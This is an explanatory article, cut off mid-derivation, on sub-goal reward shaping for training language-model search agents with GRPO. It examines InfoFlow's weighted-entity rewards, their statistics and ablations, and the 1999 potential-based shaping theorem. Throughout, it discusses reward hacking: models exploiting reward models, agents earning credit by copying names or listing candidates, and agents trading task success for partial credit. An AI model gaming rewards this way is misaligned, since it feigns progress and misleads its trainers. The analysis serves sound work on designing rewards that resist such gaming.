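# Sub-goal rewards for training language-model agents to break down hard questions

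## Why agents are given partial credit

Sub-goal reward shaping is a way of training language-model agents on questions that take many steps to answer. An agent is a large language model that repeatedly writes text, calls a tool such as a search engine, and reads the result until it gives a final answer. Reinforcement learning trains the agent by giving each attempt at a task a number called a reward, then changing the model so that the behaviour that led to high rewards becomes more likely. In the simplest set-up, the agent gets a reward only when its final answer is right. Sub-goal reward shaping adds partial credit for named intermediate results, so a failed attempt can still get some reward if it reached any of them.

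### A question with several steps

*InfoFlow* (Luo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a search agent whose training questions include this one: which album, recorded in 1955 with Mel Lewis on drums, is by a musician who played piano in Gus Arnheim's band and created a jazz camp? The answer is *Contemporary Concepts*, by the bandleader Stan Kenton. Searching for the album directly is unpromising because many albums date from 1955. The agent does better to look up Arnheim's pianists, find that Kenton was one of them and also created a jazz camp, and then go through Kenton's records for the one that fits. Finding Kenton is a sub-goal, a named intermediate result that counts as progress.

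Researchers call the model in training the policy because they treat it as a rule that gives each possible next action a probability. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the question to the final answer. The policy picks its actions at random according to those probabilities, so two rollouts on the same question can take quite different routes. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, and is typically 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. A rollout therefore gets 0 whether the policy identifies Kenton but names the wrong album or never gets past Arnheim.

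### How quickly success becomes rare

If a question takes *n* steps, each step succeeds independently with probability 0.8, and one failed step makes the answer wrong, then the chance of a correct answer is 0.8 to the power *n*. That is 33% for five steps, 11% for ten and about 1% for twenty. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same assumptions to calculate how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate. If *p* is the accuracy per step and *s* the success rate, the length is ln *s* / ln *p*. At a 50% success rate, a model with 80% accuracy per step can complete about three steps, one with 90% can complete six or seven, and one with 99% can complete about 69.

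Real agents do not follow this arithmetic closely. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 dependent tasks that call web services. The models' pass rate on the 20-task chains was 33 percentage points higher than the product of their single-task pass rates. Part of the gap may be because the chains needed fewer calls than their length suggests, since successful runs on them took a median of only 14. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", and describes a split between runs that go well and runs that derail completely.

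For a small agent early in training, though, measured success can be as rare as the simple model suggests. Before training their agent, Luo and colleagues ran it four times on each of 300 test questions. It answered correctly in 17.2% of rollouts, and all four rollouts failed on 76.7% of the questions. If every question had been equally hard, all four would have failed on only about 47%. So the successes cluster on a minority of easier questions, and on the rest the reward is sparse, meaning that it is zero on almost every rollout.

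### From rewards to a learning signal

Sparse rewards do particular damage under group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, the training method that Luo and colleagues use. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematical reasoning. Many older methods train a second model to predict how well a rollout ought to do. GRPO does without one. The policy produces a group of *G* rollouts on the same question, and the method compares each reward with the others in the group:

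$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward of rollout *i*, and *A*ᵢ is its advantage, which measures how much better it did than a baseline (in GRPO, the group's mean reward). Training makes a rollout's actions more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. With an outcome reward, every token (a word or piece of a word) that the policy wrote in a rollout gets the same advantage.

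If four rollouts on the album question earn rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, the mean reward is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.0625 for each failure and 0.5625 for the success. Their average is 0.1875, so the standard deviation is √0.1875, or about 0.433. Each failure therefore has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58, and the success has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73.

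For rewards with only two values, *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the advantage of a success as the square root of the ratio of failures to successes. One success in four gives √3, which is 1.73 again. One success in sixteen, the group size in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives √15, or about 3.87. A rare success therefore has a large effect on the policy, which is desirable if the rollout worked its way to Kenton and much less so if it guessed.

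If all four rollouts fail, the mean reward is 0, and so are the differences from the mean and the standard deviation, which leaves 0/0. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Every Rollout Fails*, write the formula with a small constant in the denominator, so every advantage is exactly 0. The rewards therefore don't change the policy, although the four attempts may have used as much computing as any others. Four successes also give advantages of 0, but then the policy can already do the task.

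How often every rollout in a group fails depends on the success rate and the size of the group. If each rollout succeeds 11% of the time, about 63% of groups of four contain no success, compared with 16% of groups of sixteen. Larger groups help only up to a point. With twenty steps instead of ten, sixteen rollouts all fail 83% of the time. Dou, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *FALCA* that every rollout had the same reward in about 66% of groups when they trained an agent for long searches. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes the result as a self-reinforcing trap, in which a policy that mostly fails produces groups without the signal it needs to correct the behaviour that made it fail.

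*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86, across training checkpoints, between the share of questions with no correct rollout and the model's relative performance. This is weak evidence that the missing signal harms the finished model, because a worse model will fail whole groups of rollouts more often anyway. Hou and colleagues came closer to testing the effect by changing what happens in exactly those groups. Plain GRPO had raised the scores of two small models by 3.7 to 5.2 percentage points on benchmarks of software repair and search. When a larger model supplied short stretches of help at a chosen point in a failed rollout, and the policy learned from the stretches that led to success, scores were 2.8 to 9.8 points higher than with plain GRPO. Some of that gain presumably reflects what the larger model knew, so it is an upper estimate of how much performance was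 lost because of groups with no correct rollout.

### Which steps deserve the credit

A group with mixed results does give a signal, but it doesn't show which steps of a long rollout caused its success or failure. Working that out is called credit assignment. Zhang (2026) argues in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on the problem, that it becomes much harder with agents, whose rollouts run from 10 to more than 100 turns. If a wrong tool call at the third turn makes a rollout fail, the dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty.

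*Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) shows what information an outcome reward loses. It sorts rollouts by whether the correct answer appeared in any passage the search tool returned, and by whether the agent's final answer was right. Some rollouts find the evidence but misuse it or run out of turns, and an outcome reward gives them the same score as rollouts that found nothing. The reward also gives a correct answer the same score whether or not it is based on what the agent read.

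Such near misses can be common. Wan and colleagues examined the failed runs on their chain tasks, excluding tasks that no model passed. In 77% of these runs, the agent had brought the system to the correct final state and went wrong only in delivering the answer. Training on the outcome alone would have penalized every action in those runs.

### What an intermediate reward can pay for

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to the original one to speed up learning. In *SpeechGym* (2026), a training environment for voice agents, the agent earns 0.1 for each tool call that executes successfully and loses 0.1 for each that fails. Four failed rollouts that each had an outcome reward of 0 might then have rewards of 0.30, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.10. The GRPO formula turns these into advantages of about 1.18, −1.52, 0.51 and −0.17, which restores a training signal and favours the rollout with the most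 successful tool calls. If all four had earned the same partial credit, the advantages would still be zero, so the extra reward helps only when it differs between failures.

Whether the reward signal guides the agent usefully depends on what earns credit. The agent can earn credit for reaching a named sub-goal. On the album question, for example, it earns credit once it has identified Stan Kenton, by whatever route. Someone has to list these sub-goals in advance, and Luo and colleagues, for instance, attach a weight to each one.

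A designer can also reward the agent for how it splits the question. One search for Arnheim's pianists and another for 1955 albums with Lewis on drums would be a sensible split, while two rewordings of the whole question would hardly be a split at all. The designer can score this without knowing that Kenton is the person to find, but needs some way to measure how good a split is.

A process reward instead depends on the judged quality of a reasoning step, whether or not the step reaches a named sub-goal. *DeepSeekMath* includes a version of GRPO in which a separate model scores every step of a solution. GRPO normalises these scores across the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from that point on. In tests with a small model on two benchmarks, this version did better than GRPO with a reward for the whole solution only. Zhang treats such scoring as credit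 assignment because it spreads a final result over the steps that led to it.

The cases that follow cover rewards for named sub-goals and for the form of the decomposition, with process rewards as a comparison, though training systems do mix them. Dou and colleagues reward each sub-goal by crediting the steps that led to it, and they also have a language model grade every turn on a scale from −1 for harmful to 2 for critical. Their agent averages 64.7 on five search benchmarks. In an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a system to measure its contribution, they removed both rewards and kept only the outcome reward, and the score fell to 60.1. The same agent scored 60.5 with only supervised training on example rollouts and no reinforcement learning. On these figures, the outcome reward alone did not improve the agent. Because the ablation removed both of the other rewards at once,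 it doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Two questions for every case

Does the added reward raise success on the final task? And can an agent earn it without serving that task?

Outcome rewards sometimes do very well without partial credit. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with rewards only for correct final answers and for putting them in the required format. Its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The starting accuracy matters because, if all questions were equally hard, a model that is right 15.6% of the time would fail all sixteen attempts on only about 7% of questions, so nearly every group of attempts would provide a training signal. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) argues that outcome rewards can also suffice for agents on long tasks, provided that the training procedure deals with several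 other faults that can stall learning. A sub-goal reward therefore has to outperform a well-run outcome-only baseline to show that it adds much.

The other question concerns reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. DeepSeek kept neural reward models, including those that score individual steps, out of its reasoning training because it had seen models exploit them in large training runs. Simple rules can also reward the wrong behavior. The *SpeechGym* bonus goes to any tool call that executes, whether or not it is needed. *Explore More, Drift Less* notes that rewarding a coding agent for the fraction of tests it passes gives credit even to programs whose whole approach is wrong. A 1999 theorem guarantees that one form of reward, potential-based shaping, leaves the best policy unchanged, but the guarantee holds only if the reward meets the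 theorem's conditions.

A rising reward during training does not settle either question. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares a reward for exactly matching the correct answer with rewards that give partial credit for overlapping words. Under partial credit, the reward rose while the agents made fewer tool calls and wrote shorter responses. Agents trained with the exact-match reward kept searching the most. The partial-credit agents may have become more efficient, or they may have learned to accept half-right answers after less research. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a separate measurement of success on the final task.

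## Weighted named sub-goals in the InfoFlow search agent

InfoFlow, the search agent from the album example, uses a simple form of partial credit. Each training question comes with a short list of names that a good search should find. Each name has a weight, and the agent's reward increases by a fixed fraction of the total weight of the names it finds. Luo and colleagues published the system in October 2025, in versions with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. They trained it with GRPO on groups of eight rollouts, each at most ten turns long.

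InfoFlow uses two language models. The researcher plans, writes search queries and answers the question, while the refiner condenses the search results so that the researcher has less text to process. During training, Luo and colleagues also insert suggested queries as hints into rollouts that have stalled. Like the sub-goal rewards, the hints are meant for questions that the policy would otherwise always fail.

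### Questions built backwards from their answers

Giving partial credit requires a list of intermediate results, but most datasets contain only questions and answers. *Open Data Synthesis For Deep Research* (Xia, Luo and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by starting from the answer. Its dataset, InfoSeek, has more than 50,000 questions and records the entities behind each one.

Two language-model agents build what Xia and colleagues call a research tree. One decides where the tree should grow, and the other reads web pages to find material. The root is a Wikipedia entity that will be the answer to the question. To make the tree deeper, the agents follow a link from an entity's article to a related entity and add that entity one level down. In a step called blurring, they also pick out facts from an entity's article that together fit only that entity, so that a question can describe it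 without naming it. Once the tree is large enough, a language model such as GPT-4.1 turns it into a question that should be impossible to answer without working through the whole tree.

One InfoSeek question is about a literary genre known as the "novel-with-a-secret". The novelist who defined it had Charles Dickens as a mentor and wrote a book that draws on legends about the Hope Diamond. The answer is the sensation novel. The wording implies a tree with the genre at the root and the novelist, Wilkie Collins, below it. Dickens and *The Moonstone* are below Collins, and the diamond is below *The Moonstone*. An agent can work upwards from the diamond to the book, then to Collins, and then to the genre.

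Xia and colleagues also give a formal definition. A question *x* has constraints *c*₁ to *c*ₖ, which an agent can look up directly, and sub-questions *y*₁ to *y*ₘ, which need answers of their own. If *S*(*c*ᵢ) is the set of entities that satisfy constraint *c*ᵢ, the answer is

$$H(x) = S(c_1) \cap \dots \cap S(c_k) \cap H(y_1) \cap \dots \cap H(y_m)$$

Taken literally, the printed formula gives an empty intersection here, because the answer to the sub-question about the novelist is Collins, and no novelist is a literary genre. For a sub-question *y*ⱼ, *H*(*y*ⱼ) must stand for the candidates that fit its answer, in this case the genres that Collins defined.

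The definition allows questions with so few constraints that several answers fit, and questions with one constraint so specific that the agent can skip the rest of the tree. Xia and colleagues choose facts to avoid both problems, but the Collins question may still have a shortcut. An agent that searches for the unusual phrase "novel-with-a-secret" might find the sensation novel without learning who Collins was.

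### A teacher model picks the weights

Luo and colleagues gave each tree to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model from Google, which weighted the sub-goals so that each question's weights add up to 1. For the Collins question, the weights are 0.6 for Wilkie Collins, 0.2 for Charles Dickens and 0.2 for *The Moonstone*. For the album question, they are 0.7 for Stan Kenton and 0.3 for Gus Arnheim.

The paper gives two accounts of which entities become sub-goals. According to the main text, every internal node of the tree (a node with something below it) becomes one, and Gemini only supplies the weights. In the prompt reproduced in the appendix, Luo and colleagues ask Gemini to select the two to four most critical entities in the tree.

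The paper's examples fit the prompt better than they fit the rule in the main text. Each question includes the facts at the ends of the branches as they are, but describes the entities at the internal nodes without naming them. Dickens and Arnheim both appear by name in their questions, so they are probably end points, which the rule would exclude. Two of the paper's three examples therefore put part of the weight on a name already given in the question.

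The prompt also gives weight ranges of 0.6 to 0.8 for a pivotal entity and 0.2 to 0.4 for a supporting one. Luo and colleagues say the weights reflect each sub-problem's difficulty and logical importance. They do not report a check of this, such as whether agents find heavily weighted entities less often, or a comparison with equal weights.

Their third example falls outside both ranges. Its answer is the racehorse Sing Sing, and its sub-goals are Owen Tudor and Tudor Minstrel, weighted 0.5 each. The question describes Sing Sing as the offspring of the horse that won the 1941 Epsom Derby. That horse, Owen Tudor, was actually Sing Sing's grandsire, and Tudor Minstrel was his sire. The question skips a generation, but the sub-goals include both horses, so a sub-goal reward might help the agent get past the mistake.

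### The weighted sum

A rollout's sub-goal score is the sum of the weights of the sub-goals it solved. If the question has *M* sub-goals and *s*ᵢ is the weight of sub-goal *g*ᵢ, the score and the total reward are

$$R_{\text{sub}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} s_i \,\mathbb{1}[g_i \text{ solved}], \qquad R = R_{\text{final}} + w\,R_{\text{sub}}$$

The symbol 𝟙 is 1 if the rollout solved the sub-goal and 0 if it didn't. *R*_final is the outcome reward, and *w* is the shaping weight, which Luo and colleagues set to 0.3.

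A rollout that solves all three sub-goals on the Collins question but answers "detective novel" earns 0.3. This is an easy mistake because Collins also helped to establish that genre. A rollout that got only as far as identifying Collins and then answered wrongly earns 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.18. A correct answer earns between 1 and 1.3, depending on the sub-goals solved, so any correct rollout in a group earns more than any incorrect one.

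Agents also get sub-goal credit when their final answer is correct, so working out the answer earns more than guessing it. An agent that guesses "sensation novel" without solving any sub-goals earns 1, while an agent that reaches the answer through *The Moonstone* and Collins earns at least 1.24.

### What the credit for Dickens rewards

The question already includes Dickens's name, so the purpose of the 0.2 is unclear. It depends on when a sub-goal counts as solved, which the paper does not specify.

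Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-Grained Search Agent Supervision*, use a similar reward and do define when an entity counts as found. Its full name must appear, as an exact match, somewhere in the reasoning the agent writes between tool calls. An agent could therefore earn the credit for Dickens by copying out the question. It could also earn 0.6 by listing every Victorian novelist it can think of, as long as the list includes Wilkie Collins. But an agent that correctly identified the novelist and wrote only "Collins" would get no credit for it.

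The rule suits the data that Zhao and colleagues use better than it would suit the Collins question. Their example starts with the question of who directed *Titanic*. The program that makes the training data replaces the film's title with a description of a 1997 film and its star, then replaces the star's name with a description too. The agent earns credit for the two removed names, which it has to find or remember because it can't copy them from the question.

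If InfoFlow instead counts a name that appears in the search results, almost any reasonable search earns the credit for Dickens. All three hint queries for the Collins question contain Dickens's name, and one also contains the title *The Moonstone*. Depending on how the system treats hint text, a stalled rollout could receive 0.4 of the sub-goal score along with the hint.

A stricter rule could require the agent to confirm that Dickens was Collins's mentor. The agent would then earn credit for the useful work of checking a condition in the question. Some later systems go further and reward a sub-goal only if the agent cites evidence for it.

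Because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, free credit distorts training only when some rollouts in the group receive it and others don't.

There is good evidence that finding the right entities correlates with answering correctly. Zhao and colleagues ran a search agent eight times on each question in a sample of their data and compared its correct and failed rollouts. The correct rollouts named more of the entities on average in 1,939 questions, while the failed rollouts named more in 487. The failed rollouts fell into two groups. Many found none of the entities, while others found as many or nearly as many as the better rollouts on the same question but still gave a wrong answer.

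The comparison doesn't show that rewarding an agent for naming entities produces more correct answers. An agent that has solved a question will usually have named the entities along the way, whether or not it is rewarded for doing so. And in a fifth of the questions where the averages differed, the failed attempts had named more entities than the successful ones.

### Where the shaping weight cancels

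Under GRPO, a sub-goal weight of 0.3 makes the final answer count for more than three times as much as all the sub-goals together, but only in groups that contain both successes and failures.

Suppose four rollouts on the Collins question all give wrong answers, with sub-goal scores of 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8. At *w* = 0.3 their rewards are 0, 0.06, 0.18 and 0.24. The mean is 0.12 and the standard deviation is about 0.095, so the advantages are about −1.26, −0.63, 0.63 and 1.26. If *w* were 0.03, each reward would be a tenth as large, but so would the mean and the standard deviation, and the advantages would be the same. Writing *q*ᵢ for the sub-goal score of rollout *i*, and *q̄* for the group's mean score, the advantage is

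$$A_i = \frac{w q_i - w \bar{q}}{w \,\text{std}(q)} = \frac{q_i - \bar{q}}{\text{std}(q)}$$

In a group without a success, any positive weight *w* cancels, so sub-goal credit has its full effect on the policy even when *w* is small. The exception is when *w* is extremely small and the implementation adds a small constant to the denominator.

This makes the credit for Dickens a bigger problem than its size suggests. If three rollouts score 0 and one scores 0.2 for mentioning Dickens, the advantages are −0.58 for the three and 1.73 for the one. A group with three failures and one correct answer has the same advantages, so the policy learns to mention Dickens as strongly as it would learn to answer correctly.

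The weight also cancels when every rollout succeeds, where an outcome reward alone would have no effect. With sub-goal rewards, three correct rollouts that solve everything receive 1.3 each. A fourth that answers correctly but gets no credit for Dickens receives 1.24, and its advantage is −1.73. Training then discourages a correct and possibly more efficient rollout because it skipped a name. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by rewarding entities only in failed rollouts. Every success then receives exactly 1, whether the answer was worked out or a lucky guess.

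In a mixed group the weight does matter. Replace the failure that scored 0.8 with a success that solved every sub-goal, which earns 1.3 at *w* = 0.3. The advantages for three values of *w* are:

| Rollout | Sub-goal score | *w* = 0 | *w* = 0.3 | *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, no sub-goals | 0 | −0.58 | −0.72 | −0.90 |
| Wrong answer, Dickens only | 0.2 | −0.58 | −0.61 | −0.64 |
| Wrong answer, Collins only | 0.6 | −0.58 | −0.39 | −0.13 |
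| Correct answer, all sub-goals | 1.0 | 1.73 | 1.72 | 1.66 |

The successful rollout dominates at every weight in the table. The weight changes the penalty for the rollout that found Collins but named the wrong genre. Without sub-goal rewards, that rollout gets the same penalty as one that found nothing. At *w* = 0.3, its penalty is about half the penalty for finding nothing, and at *w* = 1 it is about a seventh.

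How common each kind of group is depends on how often the agent succeeds. The untrained agent failed all four attempts on about three quarters of the test questions. If reinforcement learning had started with that agent, sub-goal scores alone would have determined the advantages in a similar share of groups of four. The real share was probably lower, because Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the agent before reinforcement learning and used groups of eight. As the agent improves, groups with at least one success become more common and the choice of *w* matters more.

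### How much success the reward can cost

A success always gets a higher reward than a failure in the same group, but a policy that succeeds less often can still have a higher average reward. A policy that answers 30% of questions correctly, with a mean sub-goal score of 0.4, averages 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.42. One that answers only 25% correctly, with a mean sub-goal score of 0.9, averages 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.52. Training on the average reward would favour the second policy. With those sub-goal scores, its average would stay higher until its success rate fell to 15%.

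An agent could drift this way by using its turns to collect names. InfoFlow is more accurate when it has more turns. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult research questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 web pages, its accuracy rose from 11.2% with four turns to 22.8% with sixteen. It has only ten turns during training, so using one to confirm a fact it already has leaves one fewer for finding the answer.

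There is a limit to how much success the agent can lose in this trade. Let *p* be a policy's success rate and *q* its mean sub-goal score, which lies between 0 and 1. Call the policy with the highest success rate *A*, and the policy with the highest average shaped reward *B*. Since no policy has a higher shaped reward than *B*,

$$p_B + w\,q_B \;\ge\; p_A + w\,q_A$$

Rearranging gives

$$p_A - p_B \;\le\; w\,(q_B - q_A) \;\le\; w$$

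The last step holds because two numbers between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1. At *w* = 0.3, the policy that maximizes the shaped reward can therefore be up to 30 percentage points worse at answering questions than the best possible policy.

That worst case requires policy *A* to solve no sub-goals at all. If *A* solves all the sub-goals whenever it answers correctly, its mean sub-goal score is at least *p_A*, and the loss is at most *w*(1 − *p_A*). This bound is 6 points for a policy that can reach 80% success and 21 points for one that can reach only 30%, so the guarantee is weakest on the hard questions that partial credit is meant to help with.

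GRPO can also exceed the limit, which applies to policies that maximize the average shaped reward. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra influence to questions on which the rewards differ little, and it cancels *w* entirely when every rollout fails. Because one network handles both hard and easy questions, GRPO may favor a change that raises sub-goal scores on the hard ones but lowers success on the easy ones, even when the average reward would not justify it.

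These calculations show what could happen. Zhao and colleagues found that their agents became more accurate than agents trained with plain GRPO and made fewer tool calls, rather than wasting turns collecting names. But their reward has protections that InfoFlow's formula lacks. Successful rollouts get nothing extra for naming entities, and a rollout that exceeds the limit on length or tool calls gets 0 even if it named every entity.

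### What the ablation measured

Luo and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter agent with one component removed at a time. The scores below are percentages of correct answers on three sets of questions. The first column is the average over seven general question-answering benchmarks. InfoSeek-Eval consists of 300 human-checked questions in the style of the training data.

| Version | General benchmarks | BrowseComp-Plus | InfoSeek-Eval |
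|---|---|---|---|
| Full InfoFlow-7B | 46.2 | 23.2 | 47.8 |
| No sub-goal rewards | 44.9 | 21.4 | 44.5 |
| No hints | 45.8 | 20.1 | 42.1 |
| No initial fine-tuning | 38.4 | 10.2 | 32.5 |

Without sub-goal rewards, the scores fall by 1.3, 1.8 and 3.3 points. Removing the hints lowers scores more on the two sets of hard research questions (3.1 and 5.7 points) and less on the general benchmarks (0.4). The initial fine-tuning, which trains both models before reinforcement learning begins, matters far more than either, and BrowseComp-Plus accuracy falls by more than half without it. Luo and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning from scratch does not work on questions like these, because success is too rare and the rollouts are too long. The version without fine-tuning still had sub-goal rewards, so on these figures, they do not make up for a weak starting point.

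Removing sub-goal rewards lowers the score by 1.8 points on BrowseComp-Plus and 3.3 points on InfoSeek-Eval, and chance could explain either drop. If two agents each answered a separate random sample of questions at these accuracy levels, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 2.0 points on BrowseComp-Plus, which has 830 questions, and about 4.1 points on InfoSeek-Eval.

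Both agents answered the same questions, so the real standard error is smaller, by an amount that depends on how often exactly one of them was right. The 1.8-point difference would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if this happened on no more than about 7% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions, which seems unlikely for two separately trained agents that each get fewer than a quarter of the questions right. The 13-point drop without the initial fine-tuning is more than seven standard errors, even if the samples are treated as separate.

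The InfoSeek-Eval scores seem to come from more than one attempt per question. None of the four scores corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 300, but all four would be consistent with four attempts per question. Repeated attempts reduce the error from the agent's random choices, but not the error from using only 300 questions.

The average over the seven general benchmarks has a similar weakness. Bamboogle has only 125 questions but counts for a seventh of the average, so eleven more wrong answers on it would lower the average by about 1.3 points. Luo and colleagues give no separate scores for the seven benchmarks in the ablation.

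All three scores fell, which is harder to explain by luck with the questions than a single drop would be. But the three drops come from the same pair of trained agents. Reinforcement learning can give noticeably different results when repeated with different random choices, and if the run without sub-goal rewards happened to go badly, all its scores would be lower. Luo and colleagues do not report repeated training runs, so readers cannot judge how likely this is.

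The ablation could also understate the effect of sub-goal rewards. The version without them still received hints, and Luo and colleagues observed during training that hints raised both the sub-goal reward and the final reward. Because hints turn some failures into successes, they leave fewer groups for sub-goal rewards to help. A version with neither component would have shown how much their effects overlap.

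Xia and colleagues had earlier trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the same data, InfoSeek, using standard reinforcement learning, and left rewards based on the trees for future work. Their model provides a rough baseline for an agent without InfoFlow's additions. It did better on BrowseComp-Plus than Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small commercial model that scores 15.5% in Luo and colleagues' comparison. The 3-billion-parameter InfoFlow scores 18.5%. If Flash scored the same in both evaluations, InfoFlow's sub-goal rewards, hints and other changes together added less than 3 points.

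Luo and colleagues also tried only one positive value of *w*, whereas MiRA, a web agent, was tested with several. Their ablation compares 0.3 with 0, and under GRPO even a very small weight differs sharply from 0. A weight of 0.01 would give the same advantages as 0.3 in every group where all the rollouts fail. It would have almost no effect in groups with both successes and failures, and a policy that maximizes the average reward could lose at most 1 percentage point of success, rather than 30. If most of the benefit comes from groups without a success, an agent trained with *w* = 0.01 should do about as well as InfoFlow.

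## The 1999 theorem on safe shaping and the failures behind it

Researchers rewarded agents for progress long before language models, and some of those agents collected the rewards without finishing the task. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent received a reward whenever it headed towards the goal and no penalty for heading away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because each lap earned a reward on the way towards the goal and no penalty on the way back.

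*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced well-known shaping bugs of this kind to a common cause and described a form of reward that avoids it. In another of these bugs, a soccer robot received a reward for getting to the ball as well as for scoring. Parr's lecture slides, *Shaping* (2024), describe how the robot "vibrates" against the ball, touching it repeatedly, and never tries to score.

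In the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) reduces the bicycle problem to a line of four positions with a goal at the end. The agent loses 1 point for each step and gains 100 for reaching the goal. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal. A forward step now gains 2 points and a backward step still loses 1, so going back one position and forward again gains 1. The agent can repeat this indefinitely and eventually gain more than the goal is worth. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for every step away from the goal, the agent loses 2 points on the round trip, as it did before the bonus.

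### Rewarding changes in a score

The theorem generalises this repair. The designer chooses a potential, written Φ, which is a function that gives every state a score. A state is everything about the current situation that affects what can happen next. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, it earns the shaping reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

on top of the original reward. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less: a reward that arrives *t* steps from now counts γ to the power *t* times its face value. With γ = 1, there is no discounting, and the agent simply earns the change in the score.

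Ng and colleagues proved that adding *F* leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever the potential is. The proof is easiest to see by adding up the bonuses over a rollout that passes through the states *s*₀, *s*₁ and so on to *s*_N:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The sum telescopes because each intermediate state's potential is added when the agent enters the state and subtracted when it leaves, so only the potentials of the first and last states remain. If the last state's potential is zero, the total is −Φ(*s*₀), which was fixed before the agent did anything. Every policy's expected reward from that starting point therefore changes by the same amount, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

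The ranking of policies stays the same too. As Klassen notes, a policy that was nearly optimal is still nearly optimal under the shaped reward. The shaping weight doesn't affect the ranking either, since a potential multiplied by 10 is still a potential. With InfoFlow's reward, by contrast, the agent can lose up to *w* in success rate.

A loop ends in the state where it began, so with γ = 1 its bonuses add up to zero. With discounting, a loop of *k* steps from a state *s* with a positive score lowers the agent's return by (1 − γᵏ)Φ(*s*). The agent gets exactly this amount back, because the loop delays the later deduction of Φ(*s*) by *k* steps, which shrinks it to γᵏΦ(*s*).

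This balance depends on using the same γ in the bonus and in the learning algorithm. Parr mentions that designers sometimes leave the discount out of the bonus. In that case, if the learner discounts at 0.99, an agent that moves to a state scoring 1 point higher and then straight back gains 1 and loses 0.99. It gains a net 0.01 from each loop, which is a smaller version of the bicycle's problem.

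Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any shaping reward without this form changes the best policy in at least one task. Such a reward may still be harmless in a particular environment, but the designer has to establish this from facts about that environment.

### The score at the end of a rollout

The telescoping sum still includes the potential of the final state, which can change which outcome the agent prefers. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which the agent starts in a state with a potential of 0 and chooses between two final states. The first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the second gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the first is worth 100 + 10γ and the second 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the unrewarded state whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

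Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state a rollout stops, even if it stops because of a time limit. The same state can keep its usual potential when the agent passes through it in the middle of another rollout. An agent that has built up a high potential therefore loses all of it on the last step.

InfoFlow's formula leaves out this repayment, so the agent keeps its sub-goal rewards even after a wrong answer. The weight of the sub-goals solved so far is a valid potential, and the reward would satisfy the theorem if it added each increase and then subtracted the total at the end.

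### Why GRPO subtracts the bonuses away

For a language-model agent, the state is the question plus all the text the agent has written and read so far. Training often uses no discounting, so γ = 1 is the natural case.

Suppose an agent working on the Collins question earns the increases in its sub-goal score and returns the total at the end. One rollout finds *The Moonstone* and earns 0.2, finds Collins and earns 0.6, then answers "detective novel" and loses 0.8. Its bonuses add up to 0, the same as those of a rollout that found nothing. In general the bonuses of a rollout add up to −Φ(*s*₀), and all rollouts on a question start from the same text. If *r*ᵢ is the outcome reward of rollout *i*, GRPO calculates

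$$A_i = \frac{\big(r_i - \Phi(s_0)\big) - \big(\text{mean}(r) - \Phi(s_0)\big)}{\text{std}(r)} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The potential cancels, and the advantages are the same as without shaping. Four failures still give four advantages of zero.

The cancellation is less obvious in training methods that credit each step only with the rewards that come after it. Let *G*ₜ be the total original reward from step *t* onwards. With shaping, this total becomes *G*ₜ − Φ(*s*ₜ), because the later bonuses add up to minus the current score. An agent that has already found Collins therefore has more subtracted from its total at the next step than one that has found nothing.

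This doesn't favour any particular next action, however, because Φ(*s*ₜ) depends only on the text before the step. It acts as a baseline. Write π(*a*|*s*) for the probability that the policy takes action *a* in state *s*, and ∇ log π(*a*|*s*) for the change in the model's parameters that makes the action more likely. The expected update at a state is

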